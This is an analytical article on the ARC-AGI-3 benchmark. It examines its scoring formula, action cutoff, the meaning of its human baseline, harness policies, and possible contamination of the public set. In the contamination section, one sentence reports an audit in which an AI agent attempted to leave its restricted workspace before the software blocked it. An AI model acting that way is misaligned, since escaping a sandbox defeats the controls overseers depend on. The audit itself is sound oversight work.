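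ARC Prize's experience with GPT-6 Astra also suggests that the square may matter less than both sides expected. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that an AI able to solve an environment might still need far more actions than a person. In September 2026, it instead reported a "more binary-like pattern", in which a frontier model generally plays within the human range of efficiency once it understands how an environment works.

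If that holds for other models, a strong model's score depends mostly on which levels it completes, and the exponent makes little difference. It also weakens the Foundation's original case for squaring, since there would be few slow but successful runs to separate from the efficient ones. ARC Prize still defends measuring efficiency, because a score based only on completion couldn't have shown that Astra needed fewer actions than people did. That is a good reason to count actions, but an unsquared ratio would have shown the same thing.

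The square also magnifies any change in the baseline. *Workspace Optimization* compared the old and new baselines of the 15 public environments that received new versions on 14 April. The total for sc25 rose from 216 to 350 actions. If every level's baseline rose in proportion, an agent that played as before and was slower than the baseline on every level would score about 2.6 times as much. The total for su15 fell from 566 to 361, which would cut an agent's score by about 59% under the same assumptions.

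Switching the baseline from the second-best player to the median can't lower it, so the drop in su15's baseline must come from changes to the environment or the human data. Public-set scores from before and after that date are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent.

### The cutoff at five times the baseline

In official tests, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. If people take 10 actions, the agent gets 50. The limit is meant to control costs, since a full test of a leading model could run to tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026. The technical report acknowledges that the cutoff might make scores "somewhat lower". Chollet argued in an online discussion that it makes basically no difference because the score already depends on efficiency.

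For the level itself, he is right. An agent that finishes at exactly five times the baseline earns 4%, and a slower one would have earned even less. (The cutoff also means that the Foundation's standard example, an agent that takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10 and scores 1%, can't occur in an official test.)

The larger loss comes from the later levels, which the agent never gets to play. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two of six levels, would need six times the baseline to complete the third, and would match the baseline on the rest. It scores 14.3% with the cutoff, but would score 86.1% without it. If it had needed 4.9 times the baseline on the third level, just under the cutoff, it would have scored 86.3%.

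That is an extreme case, but the pattern ARC Prize found in Astra makes it more plausible. If models play efficiently once they understand an environment, a model that is stuck for a long time and then has the right idea could do very well on the remaining levels, but the cutoff prevents us from seeing whether it would.

The cutoff lowers an agent's score much less if the agent would also have needed more than five times the baseline on all the later levels. The agent then loses at most 4 points in an environment, which is small for a strong model but large compared with the launch scores. A model that completed every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline would have scored 0 with the cutoff and 1% without it, which is more than any model scored at launch.

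Some evidence suggests that the models of early 2026 would not have gained much from more actions. According to *Workspace Optimization*, the ARC Prize analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 traced their low scores to a failure to form a stable theory of the environment. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, and GPT-5.5 didn't arrive at a theory. Such agents would probably have wasted most of any extra actions, although a few might have won a level by luck and continued.

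Courtis and colleagues used a similar rule to limit the cost of some experiments. They stopped a run once the agent could no longer score 5% on its current level, which happens at about 4.5 times the baseline number of actions. To measure how much such rules lower scores, the Foundation could let a few models continue past the cutoff on a sample of environments, then score each run with and without it.

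## What "humans score 100%" means

An AI model's official percentage comes from applying this formula to the model's runs. The human percentage in the launch sentence does not come from applying it to people's runs. When ARC Prize wrote "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", a reader could take the first half in three ways:

- Solvability: at least two people solved every environment.
- Normalisation: a player who matches the human baseline on every level gets 100%.
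- Performance: a typical person who played the benchmark would score 100%.

The tests in San Francisco support the claim about solvability. Normalisation is a convention, so test results can't confirm or refute it. The claim about performance is false for the 25 public environments, the only ones for which the Foundation has published individual results.

### Solvability

There is strong evidence that people can solve the environments. The Foundation admitted an environment only if two people had independently completed all its levels on a first run, and anyone can step through the recordings of the public ones. It also released software that replays recorded human moves. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, says this software scores 100% on every public environment.

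People outside the Foundation's study have solved the public environments too. Liu and colleagues recruited participants online and published 144 completed games, with at least one for each of the 25 environments. Participants had up to an hour per environment, compared with 30 minutes in the Foundation's study, but they first had to beat a practice game within ten minutes. The dataset contains only completed games, so it adds to the evidence that people can solve these environments but can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

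The Foundation also guaranteed the 100% figure in advance by revising or dropping every candidate environment that fewer than two people had solved. This screening is useful because it means a model's failure can't be blamed on an impossible level.

Solvability is very weak evidence of how well any one person performs, though. Suppose ten people try five environments, and a different pair solves each one. All five environments are solvable, but each person has solved only one. The technical report's conclusion that people can "reliably solve the environments" is stronger than its evidence supports. The Decoder's launch report made an even stronger claim, describing "environments that humans solve with ease".

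### Normalisation

The human line on a chart of AI scores is at 100 by definition, because matching the human baseline earns 100%. If every tester had needed twice as many actions, every baseline would have doubled and the line would still be at 100.

The April change to the rules, for example, made the standard easier to match on most public levels, yet "humans" were at 100% both before and after it.

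momom2, the critic who objected to the score's caps, complains that humans are "defined as 100% for being the baseline". That is accurate, but setting a human reference to 100 is common practice. *VISTA* also reports results on AI GameStore, another collection of games, where the scale puts the median human result at 100. The convention tells readers what a model's score is relative to. It becomes misleading only when somebody presents the reference point as a finding about people, and in ARC-AGI-3 the reference point isn't even a person, since different players set the baseline on different levels.

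### How many people finished

In April 2026, ARC Prize published the number of plays and solves for each public environment, along with the number of levels completed in the ten best runs. The last column of this table, calculated from those level counts, shows the highest average score the ten best runs could have earned, however efficiently people played.

| Environment | Levels | Plays | Solves | Solve rate | Ceiling for ten best runs |
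|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 73% | 83% |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 92% |
| sc25 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 100% |
| m0r0 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 64% | 82% |
| vc33 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 71% |
| ar25 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 74% |
| cn04 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 68% |
| sk48 | 8 | 14 | 7 | 50% | 83% |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 86% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% | 72% |
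| re86 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 45% | 69% |
| tn36 | 7 | 14 | 6 | 43% | 83% |
| sb26 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 72% |
| ft09 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 46% |
| dc22 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 71% |
| lf52 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 73% |
| s5i5 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 56% |
| wa30 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 36% | 82% |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 44% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% | 100% |
| su15 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 23% | 40% |
| g50t | 7 | 14 | 3 | 21% | 44% |
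| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 41% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% | 75% |

People solved the environment in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. lp85 lowers this overall rate because it accounts for 54 of the plays and has a low solve rate. Weighting the 25 environments equally gives 45%, and so does leaving lp85 out.

In six of the 25 environments, more than half of the players finished. In four, exactly half did, and in the other 15, fewer than half did. This is compatible with ARC Prize's statement that "typically five or more" people had beaten each environment, since 16 had at least five solvers. But each panel had ten to 15 players, so five solvers were often a minority.

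The ARC Prize web page for lp85 lists humans at 100%, although 39 of the 54 people who played it didn't finish.

People got further than the solve rate suggests. The technical report counts 1,614 completed levels in 340 of these sessions, about 64% of the levels those players could have completed. Only two people finished bp35, but the ten best players each completed at least six of its nine levels.

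The 42% depends on the test conditions. More people could presumably have finished if they had more time and less reason to skip hard environments, but the figure also leaves out some people who gave up immediately, which raises it. If the hidden environments are harder for people than the public ones, as the technical report states, the rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 42%.

No participant could have played the whole benchmark. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and at the median attempt length of 7.4 minutes, all 135 environments would take nearly 17 hours. The public data still put an upper limit on how many people could finish all 25 public environments if they tried. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished it, so even if the same people solved everything, only about one in seven would finish all 25, though a rate based on 14 people is uncertain.

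### A ceiling on the average person's score

A player who leaves an environment unfinished can't score 100% on it, because the score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Someone who completes all but the last level gets at most 71% in a six-level environment and 82% in a ten-level one. We can therefore calculate an upper limit on people's average score from the levels they completed, without knowing how many actions they took.

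In re86, which has eight levels, the ten best runs reached levels 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2. The weights of the eight levels add up to 36. The first six levels are worth 21/36, or 58.3%, and the first two are worth 3/36, or 8.3%. The average score of these ten players therefore can't be higher than

$$\frac{5(100) + 3(58.3) + 2(8.3)}{10} = 69.2\%$$

ARC Prize gives the scores of the five players who finished re86. Four scored 100% and the fifth scored 89%, because that player used more actions than the baseline. Replacing the fifth 100 with 89 lowers the ceiling on the average score to 68.1%. Including the eleventh player, who completed at most two levels, lowers it to 62.6%. The average can't be below 44%, because the finishers' scores alone contribute that much. So the average score of the people who played re86 was between 44% and 63%.

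The same calculation for all 25 environments gives an average ceiling of 72% for the ten best runs in each. This is too high for people as a group because it leaves out 92 plays, nearly all of them worse than the ones listed. The published table doesn't give the levels completed in those plays, but none can have been better than the tenth-best run in its environment. If they are included and each matched the tenth-best run (or fell one level short of finishing, where the ten best runs all finished but the unlisted player didn't), the average ceiling is 64%. If the unlisted players who failed completed no levels, it is 59%.

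The average person in the study therefore scored at most about 60% on the public environments, even if everyone matched the baseline on every level they completed.

### What did people actually score?

In an online discussion after the launch, one commenter asked what an AI would score if it picked a random human player for each environment and copied that player's moves exactly. The commenter said it was very hard to make sense of the AI scores without knowing whether the answer was 90% or 50%.

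The Foundation has the data to calculate an average human score but hasn't published one. It must have calculated something like it, because ARC Prize announced that the April changes had raised scores by half a point "for both humans and AI". That human score must have been below 100% before the changes.

momom2 estimated the human average from the technical report's charts, with help from the AI model Claude, and got a range of 40% to 80%. The completion data rule out the upper part of that range for the public set.

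A rough calculation can narrow the estimate of the average human score further. People also lose points on levels they complete if they use more actions than the baseline. Suppose action counts on a level follow a log-normal distribution and typically differ from the median by a factor of 1.5, as assumed in the earlier estimate of the baseline's error. Then the average score on a completed level, with the square and the 115% cap, is about 86%. Multiplying this by the ceiling of 59% to 64% gives an overall average of 50% to 55%. If counts typically differ by a factor of 2, the overall average falls to between 46% and 51%.

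The result from re86 suggests that slow play may lower scores less than this, at least among players who finish. The five who finished averaged 98%. Players who finish are probably also quicker than others on the early levels, and the bonus for beating the baseline on one level makes up for slow play on another.

The study by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence in the other direction. Its participants used 136,876 actions in 144 completed games, or about 950 per game. Lehmann and colleagues put the official baselines at 17,135 actions for the whole public set, an average of 685 per environment. If the completed games were spread evenly over the environments, the participants used nearly 40% more actions than the baseline. But they were told to explain their thinking in detail and not to hurry, and a few very long games can raise an average a lot, so this isn't a good measure of how a typical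 finisher plays.

The best estimate from the public data is that the average person would score about 50% under the current rules. An AI model that scores 60% would probably be ahead of the average person who took the test, although it would appear to be 40 points behind people.

Under the launch rules, people would have scored lower still, since the second-best player set the standard. One online critic calculated a score of 27% by guessing that a median person solves 60% of the environments, which was too high for the public set, and assuming that this person needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player. With the log-normal assumption and five to ten people completing each level, the launch formula gives an average of 50% to 65% on a completed level and about 30% to 40% overall.

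The Foundation says its April changes raised human scores by only half a point, but by this method the average person's score should have risen by more than ten points. Either people's action counts vary much less than the assumption allows, or the half-point figure measures something other than the average player's score. The Foundation could resolve this by publishing its calculation.

### The human figures for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

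The Foundation's leaderboard also has a human entry for each earlier benchmark, and the meaning of that entry has changed. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the change.

The ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard lists humans at 98%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. A second person scored 97%, and between them they solved every task. The 98% therefore measures actual performance, though the two testers can't be assumed to be typical.

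Ordinary people did much worse. In an independent study, 1,729 crowd-workers (people paid to do small tasks online) averaged 76% on the public training tasks and 64% on the harder public evaluation tasks. The solvability figure for the evaluation tasks was higher, at 99%, which is the share of tasks solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who attempted each.

The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard lists humans at 100%, which means that people can solve the tasks. At least two people had solved each task, but they did not necessarily complete all of it. About a third of the tasks the Foundation tested had more than one test grid, and Chollet and colleagues accepted a task if two people had each solved at least one of its grids within two attempts.

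The average person's result on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which tasks are included. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, but many of those grids were left out of the benchmark. For the tasks that were kept, they report 66% when every attempt counts equally and 75% when every task does. The LessWrong post argues that easy training tasks dominate the 75% figure. Based on a chart in the paper, it estimates an average of 4.8 solvers per task for the 120 semi-private tasks, on which the Foundation tests AI models. Nine or ten people attempted each task, so the average success rate would be at most 53%. The Foundation's web page for the benchmark gives an average of 60% but doesn't make clear which tasks that covers.

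| Benchmark | Human figure on display | What it measures | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person's score | 64% of public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Every task solved by at least two people | About 53% to 60% of tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Every environment solved by at least two people | 42% of public plays; a score of roughly half |

The designers made ARC-AGI-2 harder than ARC-AGI-1, and its tasks took people much longer, although the displayed figures make it look slightly easier.

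The display also hid when AI reached the level of the average tester. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks. That was 47 points below humans on the leaderboard, but according to the LessWrong post's estimate, it had caught up with the average tester.

The averages in the last column of the table aren't a fair comparison of the benchmarks' difficulty. A task in the first two requires completing one or a few grids, while an ARC-AGI-3 environment requires completing six to ten levels in a row. Ambiguity may also have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 average. The Foundation acknowledged that some of those tasks had more than one reasonable answer and allowed two attempts for that reason, but a person could still reason well and be marked wrong. This can't happen in ARC-AGI-3, where any sequence of moves that meets the win condition completes the level.

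### The dispute over the launch sentence

Critics objected to the launch sentence because it compares a solvability figure for humans with an efficiency score for a model. momom2 calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", a term for trying different analyses of the same data until one gives the desired result.

That accusation is too strong. The Foundation published its admission rule and its formula at launch, and there is no sign that it tried several and kept the most flattering. But the critics are right that the human figure had to be 100%, whether it stands for solvability or for the baseline, so it can't show how well people did.

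The gap between people and AI at launch was enormous whichever measure is applied to both, so the Foundation didn't need the 100% figure to show it. If the measure is solvability, people solved 100% of the environments. GPT-5.4, which scored 0.26%, can have solved at most three of the 55 semi-private ones, because the official cutoff means that a finished environment earns at least 4%. If the measure is the launch formula, the average person would have scored perhaps 30% to 40% on the public set, over a hundred times what GPT-5.4 scored on the semi-private set.

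The choice of measure matters more as AI scores rise. A reader who believes that people score 100% will assume that any model scoring lower is worse than an ordinary person. Critics pointed out that an AI playing exactly as well as a typical human would score well below 100%, and the public data confirm this.

The Foundation answers that its central claim was always solvability. In April, ARC Prize restated this "core claim" as "ARC-AGI-3 is 100% solvable by humans". On this view, the important fact is that untrained people can solve the benchmark at all. Chollet argues, according to The Decoder, that a true artificial general intelligence (AGI) will solve ARC-AGI-3 because normal humans can do so without instructions or tools.

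Whether that answer is enough depends on the definition of human-level intelligence. ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that could learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. An AGI should therefore be able to learn any game that some person can learn, even if most people would fail. Under this definition, solvability by at least one person is the right thing to establish.

Few people, and perhaps nobody, would meet the standard this definition sets. One commenter argued that a test the average human can fail isn't really a test for general intelligence, since the average human is supposed to have it. Both positions are coherent. The Foundation compares a model with what people can do collectively, while the commenter wants to compare it with one person. "Humans score 100%" is accurate only for the Foundation's comparison, but most readers would take it to be about one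 person.

The ARC Prize Foundation has since used more careful wording. In its September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra, it wrote "Humans can solve 100% of the environments", as it had in the technical report's abstract. It also described the human baseline as the median among players who completed the level.

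## Whether people and AI models take the same test

Comparing a model's score with the human baseline only makes sense if the model and the people played under similar conditions. In its April 2026 post on the human study, ARC Prize wrote that "Humans and AI received identical information." In support, it said that both got the same "system prompt", both knew which actions were available, and neither knew that the test came from ARC Prize.

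The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, prints the benchmark's full system prompt, which is the text a model receives before its first turn. The prompt has five sentences and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains that the model should reply with the exact action it wants, that the software will carry out the last action in the reply, and that the model will see its whole reply again on the next turn.

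People can't have received exactly this text, because the part about replies doesn't apply to someone pressing keys. But the claim is right about the games, since neither people nor models learned the rules or goal of any environment in advance.

Human testers may have had a hint about the scoring that models didn't. According to OpenAI, models aren't told how the test scores them and can't see their score as they play. The anonymous tester who described the sessions online recalled being told to keep the number of actions low.

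### The other conditions side by side

| | People | AI models in official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Keys and buttons | Names such as ACTION1, with coordinates for a click |
| Screen | A coloured picture | A text version of the picture |
| Memory | Their own | Whatever the test software passes on |
| Notes and code | Neither | Written notes, but no code by default |
| Limit | 30 minutes per environment | Five times the human action count per level |
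| Restarts | Current level, at any time | Current level, at the cost of an action |
| Payment | $115–140, plus $5 per environment solved | None |
| Practice | Earlier environments in the same session | Whatever was in the training data |

The controls give people a small advantage. Someone who presses the up arrow expects something to move up. A model has to answer with a name like ACTION1, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, which doesn't indicate a direction. If the baseline for a first level is 10 actions and a model uses four extra actions to learn what the direction controls do, its score for that level drops from 100% to 51%. In a six-level environment, this lowers its overall score by only 2.3 points.

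How the screen is presented probably matters more. People see at a glance that some cells form a block or that two shapes match, while a model has to work this out from text describing 4,096 cells. The benchmark doesn't require this text format. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and keeps its history, can present the same screen as an image, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of changes.

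Any choice of test format favours some test-takers over others. One online critic called eyesight a harness that people have and models don't, and suspected that people would also score 0% if they had to play from raw data. Someone from the Foundation's side jokingly proposed testing only robots that came to the testing centre and used a keyboard and mouse, which would be far harder for AI.

People could run out of time but had no reported limit on actions, so a player could use ten times the baseline number of actions on one level and still solve the environment. The official test would stop a model after half that many actions on the level.

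Models also get more tries. Each person had one attempt at an environment, whereas ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses and put the best result for each harness in its headline. Each run started afresh, so the model couldn't learn from earlier ones, but taking the best of six runs is still more generous than scoring a single run. These runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, although ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets a maximum of $10,000.

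### The launch policy of testing without a harness

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the Foundation decided not to use a harness for its official leaderboard. Every model would get the same short prompt and no tools. The Foundation wanted to exclude agents built with knowledge of particular environments or with strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. In both cases, some of the intelligence behind the score comes from the people who designed the agent.

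The technical report compares an unprepared model with a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time with no task training, strategy briefing or external tools. In an online discussion, Chollet added that a real AGI could make its own harness if it needed one.

The comparison with human testers is a good argument against a harness that contains tips for these games, since the testers got no tips. It is a weaker argument against a harness that only supplies memory, because people already have their own.

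The launch tests also used a harness in effect, because the Foundation's software controlled what a model could see and remember. OpenAI found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 screens even at one character per cell. The human baselines for the public environments average 685 actions, so a model that took that many would lose its record of the early levels long before the end.

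momom2 compares the policy to banning chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, on ARC-AGI-1. The Foundation's own account partly supports this comparison. Its technical report describes chain of thought as something that began in an outside harness and that OpenAI later built into a model called o1. The Foundation expects other general ideas to follow the same path, and once they are inside a model, they count. It also accepted that a company's model might be using tools behind its API, where the Foundation couldn't see them. A tool could therefore be acceptable if the company supplied it out of sight, but not if an outside developer supplied the same tool openly.

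It can be hard to tell whether a harness is general. Symbolica AI built one in which a coordinating model never plays but sends other models to play and reads their short summaries. Soon after the launch, in the online discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the company's statement that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts.

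### The Duke experiment

The Foundation defended its policy with an experiment. Before the launch, it sponsored a small team at Duke University to build a harness that let a model search its past actions and screens with Python code. The team worked with three environments, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and with the harness the model solved all three in about as many actions as people needed. The Foundation then tested the harness on the full public set, most of which the team hadn't been able to see.

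The technical report gives two results for Anthropic's Opus 4.6:

| Environment | Without the harness | With the Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of tr87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| bp35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Foundation concluded that the text format doesn't prevent models from playing, because Opus 4.6 did very well on tr87 once it had the right harness. That conclusion is fair for tr87, but the result doesn't rule out that a picture would have helped. The harness also let the model examine the text in a new way, by running code on it.

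The Duke team developed its harness on three environments other than tr87, so tr87 was unseen, yet the model's score there rose from zero to nearly full marks. This contradicts the Foundation's other conclusion, that harnesses like this aren't a useful measure of progress because "their performance on seen environments does not translate to unseen environments."

The average score supports the same conclusion. The Duke team's entry has 50.2% on the full public set on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results. Even if the entry scored 100% on the three environments used for development, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. The conclusion assumes that the entry used the same version of the harness, from before the team could adapt it to the other environments.

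bp35 is also a difficult test of whether a harness transfers, since very few people solved it, although most got much further than Opus 4.6.

The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 could do far more than its official score suggested when it could look things up in its own history. Some critics overstated this result. momom2 read it as showing that a human-made harness had saturated the benchmark, leaving scores no room to rise. A score of 97.1% on one environment and an average of about 50% on the public set don't show that.

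### The change of policy in 2026

OpenAI made a similar point in July with a much simpler change. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and used compaction, which summarizes older messages instead of deleting them. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games, so the objection that human designers are doing the thinking hardly applies. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are public.

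Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported two conditions separately:

- The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's model. The model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward during an environment.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

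The difference can be large, as Astra's best scores of 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second show.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own programs. It treats those runs as a different kind of test because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### Which harness is closer to human memory?

A person who presses a key still remembers why a second later, without having written the reason down. The Provider Adapter gives a model something similar. With the Standard harness, the model loses anything it leaves out of its notes.

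Losing that reasoning makes a model repeat work. Across the 167 cases ARC Prize counted in which Astra solved an environment with both harnesses at the same level of reasoning effort, it processed 49% less text in total with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had noticed the same thing with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned for less time before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. Compaction also somewhat resembles human forgetting, since people tend to forget the details of an earlier level but remember what they learned from it.

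The argument for the Standard harness is that the Provider Adapter gives a model a memory no person has. Until compaction begins, the model has exact copies of its earlier reasoning and dozens of complete screens, while few people could recall exactly what a screen showed three moves ago. The preserved reasoning is also hidden from ARC Prize, so nobody outside the model's provider can check what the model carried over, whereas anyone can read the notes in a Standard run.

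But those notes aren't very humanlike either. They work as a scratch pad, which the human testers didn't have. Astra used the notes to record the exact coordinates of controls and ordered lists of planned moves.

The Provider Adapter therefore seems closer to the way a person plays. Losing a train of thought after every move differs more from ordinary memory than remembering too much detail does. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it doesn't depend on which features each company offers.

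The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that "an assembled system" earned the 99.9% score, while the product on sale is a model. But it adds that any developer can use the same features, which weakens the objection. The human scores also measure a whole system, since the Foundation didn't try to separate the testers' reasoning from their memory.

### Why scores on the public set are a different kind of result

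The human baseline comes from people who had never seen the environment before. Nobody can guarantee that an AI system hasn't seen the 25 public environments, which are free to download. The extreme case is a replay script that the Foundation released to show that a perfect public score needn't involve any learning. The script scores 100% by repeating recorded human moves.

A less obvious case is an agent that replays an environment with notes from an earlier run. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes agents built by the software company Agno that write a manual for each game as they play. GPT-5.6 scored 96.15% on its first run through the public set. With its own manuals, it reached 100% and used 24% fewer actions in the best of three further runs.

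Weaker models gained much more from reading GPT-5.6's manuals:

| Model | No manuals | With GPT-5.6's manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.33% | 96.42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.40% | 89.31% |
| GLM-5.2 (run unfinished) | 7.92% | 83.46% |

Bedi states which runs used manuals, and argues that the manuals convey understanding rather than just store solutions. He points out that Gemini still got stuck on the sixth level of lf52, the environment with the most notes. He may be right, but a player who has read an explanation of the rules isn't learning them on first contact. A fair comparison would be with people who had read a guide to each game.

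He also writes that Gemini beat a "human baseline of 95.4", although the official baseline is 100% by definition. His figure is almost the same as the 95.3% that the community leaderboard lists for the Foundation's "Human Intelligence Harness", which is probably the replay script. Bedi's table shows this human entry completing all 183 levels, so it must come only from successful runs.

An official scorecard confirms the moves in a run, but not whether the run was a first attempt or what the agent knew beforehand. For example, Agno's software finishes a game and then replays the moves through ARC Prize's server to get the scorecard.

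Some researchers impose stricter conditions. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), every run starts with a new agent and an empty workspace, and the agent can't restart the whole game. But the paper reports that most development took place on ls20, and acknowledges that only private environments can directly test how well the method generalises.

Researchers can also check whether an agent cheated during a run. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports an audit of an agent that played all 25 public environments. The auditors found no internet access, no reading of the games' source code and no real game names in 13,335 logs. The software blocked the agent's one attempt to leave its restricted workspace.

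An audit like this can't show what a model learned in training. The public environments have been online since March 2026 and the step-by-step human recordings since April, so a newer model may have trained on complete solutions.

Some evidence suggests that memorisation of the public games has had little effect on scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public set with the official harness but 85.1% with NVIDIA's. If it had memorised the solutions in a form it could easily use, it should have done much better with the official harness. Models also did about as well on new games as on public ones. In *Continual-ARC*, GLM-5.3 Flash, which played no part in choosing the games, solved 43% of the levels in newly written games and 40% in the public ones. Claude Opus 5.5 solved every level it played in both groups.

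The second result is weaker than it looks, because agents running on Opus 5.5 wrote the new games, and several were versions of well-known puzzles.

### Training on lookalike games, and leaks

Keeping environments private doesn't prevent a company from training a model on thousands of similar games. The technical report describes how a company could do this for the earlier ARC benchmarks. A model writes new tasks, solves them and checks the answers automatically, and the company then trains it on the successful reasoning. Repeating the process could produce millions of tasks. The Foundation suspects this kind of training for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but the report doesn't extend that suspicion to ARC-AGI-3.

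Interactive games are harder to write than coloured grids, but AI agents wrote the games for *Continual-ARC*, along with a program to generate levels for each game and another to solve them. Comparing scores on new and public games can't reveal whether a model has trained on lookalikes, because that training would raise its scores on both.

Practice on lookalike environments would distort the comparison with people much more than the practice each participant got from playing a few environments in a session. The private environments have different mechanics, which limits the benefit of such practice, but the Foundation can't inspect companies' training data or know how many kinds of mechanics a large collection of lookalikes would cover.

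The semi-private environments could also leak directly through official tests. Each of Astra's twelve runs, for example, sent them to OpenAI. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, and it leaves web search off because searches could send the environments elsewhere. It also plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year to replace tasks that may have leaked.

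ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. According to its policy, a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private set has leaked. This makes sense if models normally do better on the public set, but in the same policy ARC Prize expects them to do better on the semi-private set for ARC-AGI-3, so a leak would widen the gap. Once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, the gap can't reveal a leak.

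## How AI models have scored against the human baseline

On the 55 semi-private environments, the best official AI score rose from 0.37% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. Nearly all of the rise came after June, when the best score was still about 1.5%.

### The launch scores and their revision

The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists scores for four models at launch. After changing the scoring rules on 14 April, the Foundation restated them.

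| Model | At launch | Restated in April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.00% | 0.10% |

GPT-5.4's score fell, but the new rules can't be the reason because they can't lower the score of the same run. Dropping the second decimal could explain the fall, since the restated scores seem to have only one meaningful decimal place. That would turn 0.26 into 0.2, while rounding would give 0.3.

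The Foundation hasn't given a reason for the drop. It may have corrected some hidden environments or their human data, as it apparently did for the public environment su15, whose baseline fell on the day of the change. It may also have rerun the models. Grok's result fits a rerun better, because the baselines on the levels Grok completed would have had to more than triple for a score that rounded to 0.00% to reach even 0.05% under the new rules.

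These models' scores were very close. A drop of 0.06 points in the average score over 55 environments equals a loss of 3.3 points in one environment. The first level of a six-level environment, a tutorial, is worth up to 4.8 points, so one such level could have decided whether GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 came second at launch. The four scores rose by an average of 0.08 points, much less than the half point the Foundation had estimated.

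### Why the spring models failed

The next two models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, which scored lower than its predecessor.

To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing. It wrote a correct strategy for each public environment, used AI coding assistants to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and had a person check the findings. The normal test doesn't show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize analyzed separate runs in a mode that prompts the model to describe its thinking. Its official score comes from a different run.

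Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had identified that one control rotated the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two, and it scored 0%. In cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a piece by step 23, but by step 60 it was pursuing signs of progress that didn't exist.

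The models also mistook environments for games they knew from training, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, the maze with the symbol and the switches, for Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Prior knowledge made the models waste actions on controls and goals that the environments didn't have, although the designers had worried it would give them an unfair advantage.

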